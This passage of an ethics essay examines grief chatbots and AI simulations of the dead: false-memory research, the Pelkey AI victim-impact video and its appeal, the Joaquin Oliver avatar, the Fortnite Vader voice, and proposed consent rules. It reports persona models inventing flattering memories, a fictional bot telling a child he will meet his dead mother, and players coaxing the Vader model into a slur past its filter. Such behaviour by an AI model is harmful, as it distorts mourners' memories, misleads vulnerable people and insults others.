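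Li and Lan found that idealisation often accompanied this. The woman who had corrected her father's model said she was letting his stubbornness and sternness fade from her memory, because she didn't want him "to become like that". The model made it easier for her to remember him as she preferred, though she was not deceived about anything.

In the last stage, users showed the model photographs and told it about their lives, and it responded with things they had never entered. One man shared new pictures of his village and felt that the relationship was continuing. A 29-year-old woman showed her grandmother's model an old photograph. It replied that the day had been very windy and that, when her grandmother told her to wear her scarf, she had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. She couldn't remember this and wondered whether she had forgotten it, or "did the agent invent it?"

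The scarf story flatters both of them, since the grandmother worries about the child and the child gives up her scarf. That probably makes it harder to dismiss. The model could just as easily have generated a story in which the girl sulked all afternoon, but she might have wanted to believe it less.

The order of these stages is less certain than the individual stories. Li and Lan interviewed participants only after they had started using the models, and had no earlier record of what participants remembered. They pieced the sequence together from different people's accounts rather than following each person through it. Their interview guide also asked directly whether the AI had influenced participants' memories, which may have led some to notice or imagine an influence. Mourners often idealise the dead without any software, so the memory of the stern father might have softened anyway. Li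 and Lan add that they couldn't tell how the type of relationship affected the results, and that people recruited online may be unusually open to the technology.

### Ward's argument about memory

Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the danger a name in *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion*, published in *Philosophy & Technology* on November 3, 2026. Mnemonic distortion happens when a model's misrepresentations of a dead person become part of how somebody remembers that person. On the account in SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026), the argument runs roughly as follows:

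1. Some of a persona model's answers portray the dead person truly, and others do not.
2. Both arrive through the same interface, in the same style and from the same apparent speaker, so the user can't easily tell them apart.
3. The user recognises some of the true material, which makes the unfamiliar material seem trustworthy.
4. The user therefore accepts some false material and comes to remember the person partly through it.
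5. The user's picture of the person then comes partly from the software, which damages the user's knowledge of someone they hoped to remember.

Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well, in which somebody has invented a few passages without marking them. Most of it matches what you know, so you believe the rest. The problem is worse with a persona model because people tend to overestimate how accurate language models are, they trust a source that responds to them more than a static one, and grief can impair their judgement.

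Some users say they only want to feel close to the dead person, not to get information. Ward replies that they will get information anyway. Someone who asks a simulated father about the day's news forms a belief about what he would have thought of it, whereas a photograph contains no new claims about him.

Experiments give the fourth step some support. For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) ran simulated witness interviews with 200 people. A chatbot that asked misleading questions and backed up wrong answers produced more than three times as many false memories as no intervention. Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno found an effect without leading questions in a study published in September 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), people watched a short animated clip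 of a car hitting a pedestrian and then read a summary. When the summary got a detail wrong, their memory of the clip shifted towards the summary. *MIT Study Finds AI Distorts Human Memories While Boosting Overconfidence* (Leong, 2026) describes similar results, with people growing confident about events that never took place.

Those participants had seen the event shortly before, whereas a mourner who hears about a windy day twenty years ago has much less to check the story against. But the participants had no attachment to the pedestrian in the clip. A daughter has thousands of memories of her mother, and one false anecdote may hardly affect her sense of who her mother was, even if she never stops believing it.

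Li and Lan's interviews also contain some evidence against the third step. When a model made an obvious mistake, users often remembered that they were talking to software. So errors destroy some of the trust that familiar material may build. But users catch only mistakes about things they know, and some explain those away. One man attributed his simulated uncle's forgetfulness to old age. A pleasant invention about something the user never knew is the least likely to remind them that they are talking to software.

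Ward concedes that memory is unreliable without AI, and that a sibling's version of an old quarrel can change how someone remembers a parent. But she thinks a simulation distorts memory differently. A sister can be asked how she knows what happened, and she may admit that she wasn't there. The scarf story came from a program that had witnessed nothing but spoke in the voice of the one person who might have been there.

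She also holds that the risk is "not inherent" to these systems and depends on their design. A model could mark which sentences come from the dead person's messages and which are made up, or respond that it has no record of a windy day. These measures would be harder to build into a general chatbot, where the only record may be what the user typed. They would also help only with false statements. A daughter could fill an archive with her father's 50 kindest messages and leave out 5,000 impatient ones. The model could then quote only real messages, with correct dates, and still present a flattering revision of him.

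### Eulogies, imagination and the empty chair

People created flattering versions of the dead long before chatbots existed. Eulogies usually leave out faults such as drinking and unpaid debts, and few mourners would consider this lying. In private, people imagine a dead parent approving of them, sometimes more enthusiastically than the parent ever did.

In empty-chair therapy, a client talks to a chair as if the dead person were in it, and may then change seats and answer as that person. Katherine Shear's treatment for prolonged grief includes a similar imagined conversation in which the patient supplies both sides. In a 2005 trial, 51% of the patients assigned to that treatment responded, compared with 28% of those assigned to a standard talking therapy. The treatment had other parts, so the difference can't be attributed to the conversation alone. Few people would think that a patient wrongs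 her father by having him apologize in such a conversation, and it would be odd to demand that she make him as stubborn as he was.

Some people use persona models in nearly the same way. One of Li and Lan's interviewees felt guilty because she had sometimes thought her suffering grandmother would be better off dead. Talking with the model felt like being forgiven. She said she knew it wasn't real, but it made her feel better anyway.

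The two cases differ in who writes the answer. A patient in the second chair composes her father's words herself, so she can't mistake them for new information about him. If they surprise her, she has learned something about herself, and the therapist can ask her about it before the session ends. A persona model's user reads an answer she didn't write, with details she didn't ask for, and can get another at any hour. Cooperman (2025), in *My Mother the Griefbot*, prefers to imagine talking with her dead mother and doubts the value of a machine's forgiveness. Imagination can be as flattering as software, but all of its content comes from the mourner.

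Eulogies also differ from persona models in who is speaking. A eulogist speaks as himself when he praises the dead man, and his listeners mostly knew the man and know what eulogies are like. They can judge an uncle's claim that the father "was proud of his children", whereas "I'm proud of you" in the father's cloned voice sounds like the father expressing his pride.

So these traditions support some revisions better than others. A woman who tells a model to be gentler than her father was has partly written his words herself, much as she would in the second chair. If she remembers doing so, she can judge fairly well how much weight to give the gentleness. The traditions give little support to making the model gentler when she hasn't asked for it and believes the gentleness is her father's.

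### Who is wronged?

Whether a kinder version of the dead harms them, if it can at all, probably depends on what they wanted. Someone who was ashamed of his temper might be glad if his children forgot it. A violin teacher who took pride in never giving praise she didn't mean would have reason to hate a model that called every performance wonderful. Her sternness was part of what she wanted to pass on, and her former pupils might notice that her standards were missing from a model that otherwise resembled her.

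The Kardashian compliment is open to a different objection. It used Robert Kardashian's standing with his daughter to vouch for someone else, rather than making him kinder in a way he might have welcomed. A woman who only wants to hear that her mother loved her is asking for much less, and what she wants to hear is often true.

A user who knowingly makes her simulated father nicer has little to complain about, though she may come to regret it. She has a better complaint if a provider advertises a faithful likeness but its model's training makes him nicer without her knowledge. She might then take comfort from approval he would have refused. If he seldom gave praise, she also loses the rarity that made it worth having. The stakes are higher for a daughter whose father hit her. A gentle version might give her some relief, or lead her to doubt that things were as bad as she remembers.

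Simulating a dead woman can wrong her other relatives even if the daughter using the model is happy with the result. Suppose the daughter tells the model about a quarrel with her brother over the house. A general chatbot has only her account and tends to agree with the user, so she may well read that her mother would have backed her. That counts against her brother, who can't ask their mother whether it is true.

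A model that the whole family shares can do more lasting damage. If it portrays a violent father as patient, the son who remembers the violence has to contradict a warm and familiar voice whenever he talks about his childhood. If his nieces and nephews, who never met their grandfather, know him mostly through the model, their uncle's memories will sound to them like a grudge.

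## Words the dead person never said

Most of what those nieces and nephews hear from their grandfather's model is invented. It doesn't have to flatter anyone, and some of it may be right about him. How strong a claim this amounts to depends on how far it goes beyond what he said, and on whether the model presents it as his own words or as somebody else's opinion of him.

### From quotation to contradiction

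Suppose a man once wrote in an email, "I don't lend money to family. It ends badly." After his death his grandson, who is buying a flat, asks a persona model whether he would have helped with the deposit. The model could give any of these replies:

| Kind of statement | Possible reply | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "I don't lend money to family. It ends badly." | He wrote these words |
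| Paraphrase | "I never liked lending to relatives." | He held this view |
| Extrapolation | "I wouldn't have lent you the deposit." | His view would have covered a case he never considered |
| Invention | "My brother borrowed from me once, and we never spoke again." | Something happened that no record mentions |
| Contradiction | "Of course I'd have lent you the money." | He changed his mind, or never quite meant what he wrote |

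Anyone with the email can check the quotation and judge the paraphrase fairly well. The extrapolation is a guess, because the man may have seen a first home as different from the loans he had in mind. The story about the brother is the hardest to test, since it fits the man's known views and the only people who could deny it may be dead. The contradiction is further from the record but easier to catch, because the grandson can compare it with the email. It could be right, since people do make exceptions for grandsons, but nothing the man left supports it.

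### What the first person adds

An aunt who tells her nephew that his dead grandfather "would have lent you the money" is giving her own opinion. When a model says "I'd have lent you the money" in the grandfather's cloned voice, it makes the same prediction, but the words seem to come from the one person who could settle the matter. If the grandson asks for reasons, the model will generate invented ones too.

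The difference is greater when saying the words is itself an act. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people who say "I promise" or "I apologise" are making a promise or an apology, not describing one. Forgiving is similar. A woman can report that her murdered brother would have forgiven his killer, and she may be right, but she can't forgive the killer on his behalf. A persona model that produces "I forgive you" can't do so either, however accurately it predicts what the brother would have said, because he never said it. The same holds for the apology the daughter wants from her mother.

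### The Pelkey video

An American court had to deal with this difference. On November 13, 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey, an Army veteran, at a red light in Chandler, Arizona. KSL's *He was killed in a road-rage shooting* reports that Pelkey had got out of his truck and was walking back towards Horcasitas's car. The guilty verdicts from a first trial did not stand because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. In 2025 a second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

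American courts let victims' families describe their loss before sentencing. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, collected 48 such statements from people who had known him but struggled to write her own. Kim (2025) reports in *After an Arizona man was shot* that she had not forgiven Horcasitas but could hear her brother in her head saying "I forgive him." So she wrote a script for her brother instead. Her husband and a business partner had a few days to turn it into a video, using an approximately four-and-a-half-minute recording of Pelkey and the photograph from his funeral. They digitally trimmed his beard and added a laugh.

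Wales wrote every word herself, and AI supplied only the face and the voice. The case is useful because nobody can blame what went wrong on a language model's mistakes.

At the hearing on May 1, 2025, ten people spoke in support of Pelkey, and the video came last. The figure in it first introduced itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI". Wales then had it tell Horcasitas that in another life the two men "probably could have been friends" and say, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." The video also contained real clips of Pelkey. According to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*, it included a picture he had taken of himself with a filter that made him look old.

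Some of these lines go further beyond the record than others. Wales said her brother's motto was to love God and love others, so the line about forgiveness is close to a paraphrase. The remark about friendship is an extrapolation at best, since he apparently knew Horcasitas only from the confrontation in which he died. Wales also had the figure say that the video truly represented who he was, unlike the portrayal in the courtroom. She invented that line, since her brother never saw the video or the trial.

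The judge, Todd Lang, said "I loved that AI". He called it genuine and said that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas matched the character others had described. He then sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter, where prosecutors had asked for nine and the defence for seven. Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* reports that Horcasitas also received more than two years for endangerment, and that Lang let him serve the two terms at the same time. Prosecutors had wanted him to serve them one after the other, which would have kept him in prison longer.

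Wales's accounts of the forgiveness have varied. In 2025 she said she wrote the script knowing that her brother would have forgiven the man. O'Grady reports that at Harvard in October 2026, she said she had stopped short of scripting forgiveness because she didn't know whether he would have given it. Both accounts may be honest, since people can feel sure of something and still hesitate to attribute it to someone else. The script fits the later account, because the figure professes a belief in forgiveness but never says "I forgive you." Despite Wales's care over the wording, Lang credited the dead man with forgiving, which the script had left out.

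### Why the appeals court rejected it

Horcasitas filed his appeal on the day he was sentenced, according to the docket of the Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Horcasitas* (2026). His lawyer, Jason Lamm, told Michigan Public (2025) that victims had an "unfettered right" to share their views, but questioned how far the judge had relied on the video. The defence had not objected at the hearing, so the appeals court reviewed the case only for fundamental error, a demanding standard that required Horcasitas to show that the mistake had made the proceeding unfair.

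On September 30, 2026, a three-judge panel upheld the conviction, vacated the manslaughter sentence and sent the case back for resentencing. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. No Arizona court had ruled on an AI victim video before.

The panel's reasoning was partly about reliability. The state had argued that the video was reliable because Wales and her brother were close, it reflected what she believed he would have said, and it agreed with something Pelkey had written, which his brother read out in court. The panel answered that the video "does not reflect actual events" and came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister". It compared the video with photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, which the Arizona Supreme Court had considered in a 2013 decision. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video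 Swayed the Judge*, explains that those photographs had come close to the limit of what was fair. But they showed something that had happened, and the panel had no objection to the real clips of Pelkey for the same reason.

The state's evidence that Wales and her brother were close supports less than the state intended. It makes it more likely that she was right about his general outlook, but it is much weaker evidence of how he would have felt towards the man who killed him, a question he never had the chance to consider. Kathleen Coleman, a classicist who spoke alongside Wales at Harvard, objected that "nobody is ever completely predictable."

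The other part concerned whose view the judge was hearing. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family had argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from others shown at sentencing. They had a point, since American courts tolerate very emotional videos. In 2008 the US Supreme Court declined to review a California death sentence although jurors had watched a 20-minute film of the victim's life set to soft music. But the victim's mother narrated that film, so the jurors always knew whose account it was. The Arizona panel objected that Wales's video "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes the victim would have said and the victim's own voice.

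### Why the disclaimer did not help

The panel added that "No disclaimer could cure that error", citing the figure's claim to be a true representation of Pelkey. In *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, Brown (2026) likewise reads the ruling as being about misattribution, which disclosing the use of AI did not fix.

The video's disclaimer accurately explained that AI had recreated Pelkey from his picture and voice, but it did not identify who had written the words. It was also in the first person, so Pelkey himself appeared to be vouching for the recreation.

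A better disclaimer might have named Wales as the writer, but Lang seems to have understood that already. He told the family that they had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it". Yet he also contrasted the family, who demanded the maximum sentence, with Pelkey, whom he "didn't hear" asking for it. He treated the family and the figure as separate speakers who disagreed, although Wales had written the figure's lines. A disclaimer can correct a false belief about where words came from, but Lang apparently had no such belief and still treated the words as Pelkey's.

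This also weakens an early defence of the video. Maura Grossman, who studies AI in legal cases, told Kim that the video's impact was limited because it went to a judge and not a jury. Gary Marchant, a law professor on a state committee about AI in courts, thought its value outweighed the risk of prejudice. Their expectation was reasonable at the time, but a judge can evidently mistake a sister's script for her brother's opinion despite his training.

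The panel's finding about the effect on the sentence is easier to question. The judges admitted that they couldn't tell exactly how the video had influenced Lang, but had "no question it played a role". Ten and a half years was the presumptive (standard) term for the offence, so Lang might have imposed it anyway. Wales told Gault that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, although Bot Mutiny notes that his remarks in the opinion refer to it several times. The forgiving message could have lengthened the sentence, rather than shortening it as one might expect, by making the dead man more likeable and his loss more vivid. Wales has said that she wanted the maximum and meant the video to sway the judge.

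The court set no date for resentencing. Bot Mutiny reported in early October that there was still no firm date, and O'Grady's account of November 2 mentions no new sentence. Gault expects Lang to preside again. Wales says she is ready to read the script aloud herself: "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will." If she does, Lang will hear much the same words from the person who wrote them, and he can weigh them as he would any sister's opinion of her brother.

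### Joaquin Oliver's interview

When a simulation of a dead person is used in politics, no judge decides what the audience may hear. On August 4, 2025, which would have been Joaquin Oliver's 25th birthday, the former CNN journalist Jim Acosta published an interview with an AI version of Oliver that Oliver's parents had made. Acosta asked the avatar, an animated photograph with a synthetic voice, what had happened to Oliver. It replied that he "was taken from this world too soon due to gun violence while at school". When Acosta asked for a solution, it recommended stronger gun laws, mental health support and community engagement.

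At 12, Oliver wrote a school letter in favour of background checks for gun buyers, so support for stronger gun laws is a modest extrapolation. The rest of the answer resembles what a general chatbot might produce about gun violence for anyone. Viewers are less likely to notice this in an interview than in a prepared speech, because they expect the answers to come from the person giving them.

Many people criticised Acosta for interviewing an avatar when living survivors of school shootings could have spoken for themselves. Joaquin's father, Manuel Oliver, replied that the interview had been his and his wife's idea, and that critics of the AI were upset about the wrong problem. He is entitled to campaign in his son's memory, and has done so in his own name for years. Nobody watching could have thought that Joaquin was alive.

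The avatar still makes the campaign's claims harder to dispute than the father's own speeches do. If he argues that a law would have saved his son, an opponent can disagree with him, but an opponent who disagrees with the avatar seems to be contradicting a murdered teenager. The parents could get much of the same force honestly by reading out the letter, which contains an opinion their son did hold. Pelkey's family also had something he had written himself, and nobody on the appeals court objected to that.

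### Darth Vader in Fortnite

The actor James Earl Jones, who died in September 2024, had agreed late in life to let Lucasfilm recreate his Darth Vader voice from old recordings. In May 2025 Epic Games added a Vader character to its game *Fortnite* that could talk with players. A Google language model generated the replies, and a synthetic copy of Jones's voice spoke them. Jones's family supported the project, saying he had always wanted fans of all ages to keep experiencing the character.

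Players soon got this Vader to repeat swear words and a slur. Epic said that it changed the software within half an hour.

Everybody knew that Vader is fictional and that AI was generating his lines, and nobody took the slur for Jones's opinion. But clear labelling isn't all that matters. An actor who agrees to play a villain normally sees a script and can refuse a line. Jones had no such chance. The players partly wrote Vader's lines, and neither Jones's family nor Epic approved them before players heard them.

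He did give permission, and it would be unfair to call it worthless because of one bad afternoon. But someone licensing their voice for open-ended use would need to specify what it must never say and decide who can switch it off when a filter fails. A memorial company has the same problem if a visitor to a dead woman's page coaxes the model of her into insulting her sister.

### What can justify putting words in someone's mouth

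Invented speech needs a better justification when it affects people outside the dead person's family. Oliver's mother spent hours with the avatar and loved to hear it say "I love you, mommy," according to his father. She knew her son, presumably heard him say such things when he was alive, and is the only person misled if the avatar gets him wrong. Acosta's viewers did not know Oliver. Horcasitas faced years in prison and could not question the man whose supposed feelings the judge was weighing.

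A relative who knew the dead person well can be justified in saying what that person would probably have thought. But the studies of medical surrogates suggest that relatives tend to overestimate how well they can judge this, and their judgment is least reliable about events unlike anything in the person's life. Even a good prediction that the person would have apologized or forgiven someone is not an apology or a pardon from them.

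**Family agreement** addresses a different complaint, that one relative has taken control of a memory that belongs to several. It can make a private memorial acceptable to everyone who has to live with it, and heirs may also have the legal power to license the dead person's voice. But a family can agree on something untrue, and its agreement has no authority over a defendant or a voter, who never accepted it as a substitute for the person's own word.

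Labelling helps most where listeners would otherwise take a synthetic voice for a recording. Beyond preventing that mistake, a label is of little use unless it names the writer as well as the technology, because listeners learn more from "written by his sister" than from "recreated through AI". Some of the effect will survive any label, as it did with Lang, because a familiar face and voice can move people who know how they were made.

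This supports a rule that courts should play real recordings, read out what the person wrote, and let relatives give their opinions as themselves. A campaign could reasonably follow the same rule, though breaking it does less damage there. If a father's argument is less persuasive when he makes it himself than when a simulation of his son makes it, the difference comes from an endorsement his son never gave.

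Private use allows more freedom to give the dead person new words. The daughter who wants her mother's apology could write it herself, as a patient in empty-chair therapy does, and have the cloned voice read it back. A model that speaks about the mother in the third person could instead tell her what her mother wrote about their quarrel, and whether her mother ever expressed regret to anyone. If it finds no regret in the messages, it should tell her so, even though that may be very hard for her to hear.

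## Who decides when the claims conflict

Even if the model finds no regret in the messages, the daughter can tell it to apologise. Her mother refused to allow that, and her brother may want something else. The model can't follow all their wishes, so one person's have to come first.

### Four rules

Each of these rules puts a different party in charge:

- **The dead person's veto.** Nobody may build or use a model in a way that the represented person refused. If she refused nothing, the living decide.
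- **Control by the estate.** The executor decides. Once the executor has distributed the property, whoever holds more than half of the dead person's rights decides. Everybody else can only try to persuade them.
- **The mourner's needs first.** The provider offers a bereaved user whatever is likely to help that user over the following years, even if the dead person or the estate objected.
- **Joint consent.** A model may do only what the represented person agreed to while alive, and only if the estate and each user agree too. Silence counts as a no. A user who withdraws ends her own conversations, and an estate that withdraws ends the model.

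The best argument for giving the dead person a veto is that they alone can't argue later. The son can renegotiate with the company and the daughter can change her mind, but their mother had to say everything in advance. Respecting a refusal is also usually much less of a burden on the living than obeying a demand.

The veto looks worst when the dead person badly wronged the person who wants the model. Suppose a man who beat his daughter left a note forbidding anyone to simulate him, and years later her therapist suggests she confront a simulation of him. Spitale and Germani mention such confrontations as a possible future use, though they know of no published study that endorses them. The therapist may be wrong about the benefit, but it is hard to accept that the father should decide. Defenders of the veto could make an exception for the dead person's victims, but a living person would then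 have to judge who qualifies.

The practical argument for estate control is that somebody has to sign or refuse contracts, sue impostors and respond when a provider changes its product unexpectedly. A provider can also check who the executor is far more easily than it can find out what the dead person wanted. But suppose a woman dies without a will during a bitter divorce. In many places her husband is still an heir until the divorce is final. Under estate control, he could commission a model of her that forgives him and forbid her sister to make one.

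Putting the mourner first avoids the dispute over whether the dead can be harmed, because the person it protects is alive and will feel the effects. Lindemann gives priority to bereaved users for a similar reason. A difficult case for this rule is a man who sincerely grieves for a woman who had a court order to keep him away from her. Talking with a model of her every night might help him. Counting only mourners she would have welcomed would exclude him, but it would also put her wishes before his needs.

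Under joint consent, nobody becomes a persona model or has to talk with one against their will. But joint consent also forbids some harmless things. Suppose a soldier died in 2004 and left a bundle of letters, and his widow, parents and children would all like to hear a cloned voice read them aloud. He wrote the words and nobody objects, but joint consent forbids the reading because he never agreed to a cloned voice.

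### Three imaginary services

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska developed their proposals from three fictional services, all of which they thought companies could already build and legally sell in 2024.

MaNana, the service in their first story, simulates grandmothers. Bianca, 35, gives it the text and voice messages of her grandmother Laura, who died seven years earlier. It copies Laura's accent and typing errors, and Bianca is delighted until her free premium trial ends and the advertisements start. As she cooks carbonara from Laura's recipe, the bot recommends ordering a portion from a delivery service instead. Bianca feels she has disrespected her grandmother and wants to say goodbye to the bot, but the company lets her delete only her own account.

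Laura died before such services were widely known, so she had not refused them, and a veto wouldn't have protected her. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think even her consent would not have been enough, because a company that treats her data only as a source of profit can still violate her dignity.

In the second story, a dying woman called Anna uses an app called Paren't to train a model of herself for her eight-year-old son, Sam. Her husband agrees. After her death, Sam speaks of her in the past tense and the bot corrects him by saying "Mom will always be there for you." Later it tells him they will soon meet in person. Both parents had consented with Sam's welfare in mind, but he still ends up confused about whether his mother is dead. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would restrict these services to adults, whatever the parents want.

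### Henry's twenty-year subscription

In the third story, the dead person wants the model and his children don't, which reverses the usual conflict. Henry, who is 67 and in palliative care, secretly uses a service called Stay to make a model of himself so that his grandchildren can get to know him. He also thinks it would be a meaningful farewell to his adult children, Rebecca and Simon, and names them as its users without asking.

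A few days after the funeral, Simon and Rebecca both receive an email with a link. Simon prefers to grieve in his own way and ignores it. The system sends him reminders and updates, some written by the simulated Henry. Rebecca finds the conversations comforting at first, but having them every day wears her out. She feels guilty about stopping because she knows her father wanted this, and she worries about what would happen to the bot. After talking with a therapist and with Simon, she asks the company to deactivate it. The company refuses because Henry paid for twenty years in advance, and switching the model off would break its contract with him.

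The company has a point, since a provider should normally keep its promises to a customer who has died. It could promise Henry that it would store the model and keep it available for twenty years, but his children's attention wasn't the company's to sell. It should have stopped emailing Simon as soon as he showed no interest.

Whether to delete the model is a harder question, because Henry made it partly for his grandchildren. If the youngest is four, she might want to talk with it at eighteen, but her mother and uncle would already have decided for her. The company could instead deactivate the model, contact nobody, and reactivate it if a grandchild asks as an adult. This would keep most of the promise, but it might not give Rebecca much peace if she felt that her father was still waiting somewhere.

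Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose the principle of mutual consent. Under it, a service must get users' explicit agreement before introducing them to a model, whether it asks before or after the death, and must let them leave at any time. Models of private people should stay on dedicated platforms and off social media, with no notifications elsewhere. It would be kindest if Henry asked his children himself while he was alive, because even a polite email from the company tells them that the model exists.

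Their rules for ending a model don't quite fit Henry's case. They want providers to retire a model when the person who supplied the data and created it asks, or after a long period without use. Their example is Google's policy of deleting accounts after at least two years of inactivity. Henry created his own model, so no living person could make the request. If Rebecca and Simon both stopped using it, the disuse rule would probably end it long before the twenty years were up, and the four-year-old would lose her chance unless the company made an exception.

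Mutual consent is also less strict about the dead person's consent than its name suggests. Öhman and Floridi would ban simulations of relatives and friends who had not consented. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want designers to encourage people to record their consent, but think a ban is unworkable, partly because providers could hardly verify that consent. They would instead have the service ask the user questions, such as whether the dead person ever talked about how to be remembered. These questions might make a thoughtful user stop, but the daughter in the invented family already knows the answer and could carry on.

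### Stricter conditions

Spitale and Germani require an explicit decision by the person while alive, and the "affirmative permission of every party implicated". The model may use only data that the person provided for this purpose. It may be used to help people grieve or to preserve a legacy, but not for commerce, politics or court proceedings. They exclude uses like the Pelkey video partly because dying might have changed Pelkey's outlook, and no data about his life could show how.

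Under one proposal, the heirs or the estate can revise, pause or permanently retire the model, and the company acts only as a custodian. But the model may not simulate new memories or develop beyond limits the dead person set, and its function should be "archivistic rather than generative". The model Michael Bommer agreed to composes new replies, so it might not meet this standard despite his consent.

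The proposal needs to specify whether "every party implicated" includes relatives who will never use the model, because if it does, any of them can block it. The proposal also implies that an heir with the power to revise a model may not remove the dead person's limits, but it needs to specify who would stop an heir who tried.

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm looked for conditions that people with very different moral views could accept. Their Minimally Viable Permissibility Principle covers "digital duplicates" of the living and the dead, and *Digital dybbuks and virtual golems* applies it to simulated Holocaust witnesses. According to the principle, making and using a duplicate is permissible if:

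1. the person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use;
2. it has at least some positive value, and not only in the eyes of someone who profits from it;
3. people who interact with it know what it is;
4. somebody takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks;
5. the situation is not one that calls for the real person.

These conditions are jointly sufficient, but Danaher and Nyholm don't claim that each is necessary. A duplicate that fails one might still be permissible for another reason.

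Under the consent condition, a person should be able to inspect the duplicate before others use it, withdraw consent later, and decide again if its use changes. A dead woman can do none of this, so her consent covers only the uses she foresaw. If she never consented, Danaher and Nyholm suggest a waiting period, perhaps about 70 years, as with copyright, with possible exceptions such as research on public figures. Hardly anyone who knew her would be alive by then, so a wait that long would rule out nearly all grief chatbots made without consent.

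They consider the objection that if a man may pin his boss's picture to his bedroom door and throw darts at it, he should also be allowed to simulate his boss in private. They reply that a simulation requires much more personal data and is hard to keep private. This reply is weaker in the daughter's case, because she already has her mother's messages and may never show the chatbot to anyone.

The fifth condition is a bigger problem for the daughter. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of someone too busy to talk with their spouse in the evening who sends a duplicate to listen. The spouse wants the real person's attention. The mother isn't avoiding her daughter, but an apology also has to come from the person who did the wrong. On this view, a simulated apology would be doubtful even if the mother had agreed to it.

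The proposals give different answers when the parties disagree:

| Disagreement | Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska | Spitale and Germani | Danaher and Nyholm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person refused, but a relative wants a model | The service asks the relative to consider the person's wishes | Not acceptable | The consent condition fails |
| The person left no instructions | A relative may go ahead after considering the same questions | Not acceptable | Wait, perhaps for decades |
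| The person wanted a model, but a son doesn't | The son need not use it, and the service must leave him alone | It needs his permission if he counts as "implicated" | His distress is a risk to reduce |
| The users want to end it | Each may leave, and the model closes if its maker asks or nobody uses it | The heirs or the estate decide | No rule for the time after the person's death |

### Four separate decisions

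Much of the trouble comes from letting one party decide everything. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) treats simulations as tools for particular contexts. In its framework, the relative weight of permission, transparency, authenticity and access can differ between, say, medicine and memorials. The weights could also differ between decisions about a single model.

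The dead person has the best claim to decide whether the model may exist, because it is a model of her and a refusal usually leaves her family with everything they had before. The case of the violent father shows that the dead person's wishes can't always prevail. If she never said what she wanted, close relatives have to decide, and they should be more cautious about a model that invents speech than about one that replays recordings.

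The estate is better placed to decide on the model's public and commercial uses, since somebody has to answer requests for as long as the model runs. But it should stay within what the dead person allowed. A father who made a model of himself for his children hasn't agreed to let it advertise a bank. Private use is different, as the divorcing husband shows. The estate has little reason to stop a sister whom the dead woman loved from using the model. Each living person should also be free not to use it.

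A user talking to a model of her dead mother can reasonably choose the subjects and ask it to avoid painful ones. But the model should follow the record on what her mother thought or did, because the user's wishes can't settle those questions. Otherwise she risks mnemonic distortion, in which the model's inventions become part of her memories. Outsiders also need protection, because they can mistake invented words for the dead person's views. In *State v. Horcasitas*, even a judge treated the script a sister wrote for a simulation of her brother as his opinion. People can agree before they die to let a model say new things in their name, but their consent doesn't make what it says accurate.

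The living users should have the most say in when the model is shut down, because they have to live with it. The dead person may set an early closing date, which works like a refusal to be simulated after that date, but shouldn't be able to force anyone to continue. One user's wish to stop shouldn't automatically end the model for the others. If a brother holds the account and wants to stop, he could give his sister a few months to take it over before he closes it.

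This division handles Henry's case better than any of the four rules. He could decide that the model should exist, and his children could decide to have nothing to do with it. But the decisions aren't fully independent. If a mother allows an archive and her daughter controls what it says, the daughter can turn it into the chatbot her mother refused. So whoever permits a model has to specify what kind, and later decisions have to stay within that permission.

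### Turning a rule into behaviour

A memorial company that followed the mother's letter would start by refusing to build the chatbot. Its sign-up form could ask whether the person is dead and what instructions, if any, she left about simulations. If a user reported a refusal like the mother's, the software would offer an archive and disable generated speech. The user could lie, but the form would make honest users consider whether she left instructions, even if they had never thought about it before.

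If nobody knows what the person wanted, the company could make the third-person mode the default. The model could also switch modes during a conversation. Suppose a woman authorised first-person answers only about her childhood, and her son asks whether she would have liked his new wife. The model could stop speaking as her and tell him what she wrote about his earlier girlfriends, or say that it has nothing relevant.

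**Marking recorded words** is easy if the system uses nothing else. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* describes how HereAfter AI and StoryFile retrieve stories and answers that people recorded. If a system also generates text, letting the language model label its own quotations would be risky because it can invent them. Ordinary software could instead compare each passage with the stored messages and add quotation marks and a date only to exact matches. When the system speaks aloud, it could play the mother's original recordings and read everything else in a voice that is clearly not hers.

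After telling the daughter that it found no apology in the messages, the model could offer to help her write down what she had hoped to hear. It shouldn't add that her mother would never have apologised, because that would be as much an invention as a made-up apology. It also shouldn't suggest that her mother felt no regret, since people often regret things without writing about them.

To retire a model, the provider would give notice, let users save the original recordings and their conversations, and then delete the software that speaks as the dead person. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska like a suggestion by the researchers Katie Gach and Jed Brubaker that families could treat the deletion as a shared ritual. But the provider can delete only its own copies, and Danaher and Nyholm doubt that anyone can reliably keep control of something so easy to copy.

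If the provider of a general chatbot makes respecting refusals an ordinary default, the daughter can override it with one more sentence. The provider could make it a rule that users can't override, but the model would still know only what she types. Banning all first-person simulations of the dead would solve that problem, but it would also stop people whose relatives had agreed.

### What providers' policies cover

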